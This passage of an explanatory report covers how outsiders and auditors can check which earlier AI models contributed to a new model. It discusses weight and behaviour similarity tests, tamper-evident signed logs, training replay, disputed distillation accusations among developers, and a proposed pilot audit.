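| Starting weights | Qwen share of closest models, by weights | Qwen share of closest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
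| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole collection | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. In the row for NVIDIA's own weights, the models were no closer to Qwen by weights than chance would suggest, but they were somewhat closer by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training text, which could explain this gap, but so could differences between the two collections or methods.

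These averages reveal little about any single model. In Cisco's collection, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen weights and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. At least one model with Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 closest in VAIL's collection. The study also relied on public documentation to determine each model's true lineage. The researchers used Google and Meta models for comparison because nobody had documented a direct link to Qwen's weights, but they note that this doesn't prove there was none.

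### Checking the company's own records

Model B's work as a judge and test grader happened on the developer's computers, so internal records are the most direct evidence of it. A signed log would make those records hard to change later. Each time Model B scored a batch of answers, the training software would record the time, the model's exact version, and hashes of the answers and scores. It would add the hash of the previous entry and sign the new entry with a digital key. If someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the hash stored in the next one, so they would have to rewrite every later entry too. If the developer sent the latest hash to an outside body each night, it couldn't rewrite last month's log undetected. Similar logs could cover training data and changes to code.

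Storage would be cheap. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for a billion scored answers would take 32 gigabytes. Even the full training text of Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 20 trillion tokens and roughly four bytes per token, would take about 80 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Getting every team and tool to use the log would probably cost much more. AIBoMGen, the tool that writes a record while a model trains, does part of this work.

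A signed log shows that nobody has changed the entries, but the entries could still have been false or incomplete from the start. An auditor can catch some errors by repeating the work. For example, the auditor could have Model B rescore a sample of stored answers, which would take very little computing and should give nearly the same scores.

The developer can also prove what it trained a model on by saving the weights at regular intervals, along with the exact data used in between. The auditor picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training, and checks that the result matches the next saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. If the run has 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 30 of them takes about 3% of the original computing. A developer that had used undeclared data in 100 of the intervals would have about a 96% chance of being caught (1 −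 0.9^30), but one that had used it in a single interval would have a 3% chance.

This check can show that a particular file went into training, but the auditor would need the log to show that Model A wrote it.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show an auditor that the developer trained on the declared data, without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, and public demonstrations seem to have covered only models much smaller than frontier models. Repeating parts of the training is more practical, but the auditor needs access to a large computing cluster and to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

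### Most of a lineage leaves little trace

Outsiders can detect inherited weights better than any other kind of link, but these links are among the rarest. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a system that reads technical reports, model cards and code to trace the models and datasets behind a release. For four unusually open releases, it found 1,654 links that a second check confirmed. Only 28 were inherited weights. In another 350, developers had used a model or dataset to generate, filter or otherwise process training data, and 360 concerned evaluation or experiments that guided development.

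The developers had not known about some of the links. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but the system traced one of the model's datasets to code that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The system also found training scripts showing where Qwen3-32B had judged answers for Olmo 3. Claude did both the tracing and the checking, so the count may include mistakes that it made in the first step and repeated in the second.

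Adhikesaven and colleagues argue that filtering, judging and synthetic data "leave little or no trace in model parameters". That fits the experiments on detecting teacher models, where detection worked best when one teacher supplied most of the final training data. The table shows the limits of each method.

| Contribution | From outputs | From weights | From internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Often, if the auditor tests the right parent | Usually | Yes, from saved weights and file hashes |
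| Data | Sometimes, for a major teacher; rarely for a filter | Rarely | Yes, if the developer logged who wrote or filtered it |
| Reward signals | Perhaps a suspicious habit, but not a reliable link | Rarely | Yes, by rescoring stored answers |
| Evaluation | No | No | Yes, from test files and grading logs |
| Research work | No | No | Partly, from code history and saved conversations with AI tools |

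An earlier model's evaluation and research work may leave no trace in the new model. If Model B wrote a safety test and the developer never trained on the results, Model C's weights would be the same no matter who wrote the test. If an AI agent wrote the code for a training run, a person could have written the same code and produced the same model.

### Why "no other model" is harder to verify

An auditor can confirm that Model A contributed to Model C with one good piece of evidence, such as a watermark trace or a log entry. It is harder to confirm that no other model contributed, because that means ruling out every other model, including private ones the auditor can't test.

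Failing to find a contributor is also weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose one in five developers secretly trained on a certain teacher's text. An auditor's test catches 79% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the same rates as in the Meta experiment with the easiest watermark setting. If the test is positive, the chance that the developer used the teacher rises from 20% to about 99.5%. If it is negative, the chance falls to 5%. With the hardest setting, where the test catches 45%, a negative result lowers the chance only to 12%. For a kind of contribution that no test can detect, the chance stays at 20%.

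Testing more candidate teachers brings more false alarms. An auditor who tested 1,000 unrelated teachers at a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). A stricter threshold would lower that chance but miss more real teachers.

Internal records are more useful for checking this kind of claim than any test of the finished model. If an auditor could confirm that the declared data and scores account for every training step, that would rule out an undeclared dataset. The auditor would still have to establish who or what wrote the declared data.

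### Accusations of undeclared distillation

Developers accused each other of secret distillation throughout 2026, and the evidence came largely from the developers whose models had allegedly been distilled. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and MiniMax had trained models with Claude, and it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

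OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs (*DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026).

The number of exchanges that Anthropic counted in February is large enough to matter for training. NVIDIA used less than a quarter as many examples, 3.7 million mathematics solutions from DeepSeek models, to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Ultra. But account records can show only that someone collected the text. Evidence that a particular model trained on it has to come from the model or its developer's files. Outsiders also have to trust the accuser's judgment about which accounts were fraudulent and who was behind them, because only the accuser has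 the full account records.

The accused companies' own replies are harder to find than the accusations. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that the Chinese government made the opposite complaint in July, that US firms were training their models on Chinese examples. At least one US company, NVIDIA, has done this openly, using models whose licences allow it, so the dispute is about permission and disclosure as well as copying.

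Tests of the models themselves haven't settled these disputes. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose teachers are uncertain:

- For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match.
- For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top.
- For OpenAI's own GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier QwQ model ranked highest.

The GPT-OSS result is especially doubtful because the researchers had no recent earlier version to compare it with, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The match could also come from a shared ancestor, since o1 may have influenced all of these models. The researchers call the three cases preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research, though the finding about GPT-OSS is unflattering to the company.

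Anthropic made its February and June accusations before it announced its watermark. In a future dispute, it could give the watermark's key to an independent auditor, who could look for a trace of the watermark in the accused company's model. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a count of accounts, though a negative result wouldn't clear the company.

### A pilot audit

The best test of how well outside auditors can check lineage statements would be to give them some false ones. An independent body could train 210 small models and write a lineage record for each. It would leave one real contributor out of 150 records, with 30 omissions for each of the five kinds of contribution, and make the other 60 complete. Undeclared teachers would supply from 1% to 50% of the training data, and some would be private models that the auditors couldn't test.

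Several teams would examine the models using only their outputs, then their weights, and finally their internal logs. At each stage they would say which records they thought were incomplete, what was missing and how sure they were. The organisers would publish the results for each kind of contribution and count false accusations separately. Even if the teams wrongly flagged none of the 60 honest records, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 5%, so a regulator would need a larger trial before relying on the tests to impose fines.

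If outputs alone were enough for the teams to find most teachers that supplied a tenth of the data, a regulator could screen the EU's public summaries without entering a company. A rule on naming judges would need inspectors to enforce it if the teams found undeclared judges only in the logs.

A trial on small models can't show whether this works in the messier conditions of a frontier company, so a second trial would need at least one large developer to take part. Staff who hadn't worked on the audit would copy the complete lineage record of a released model, then delete ten true entries from the copy and add five false ones. Inspectors would get the altered copy and two weeks with the company's logs, code and engineers. They would report how many of the 15 changes they found, how much computing they used, and which contributions had left no record.
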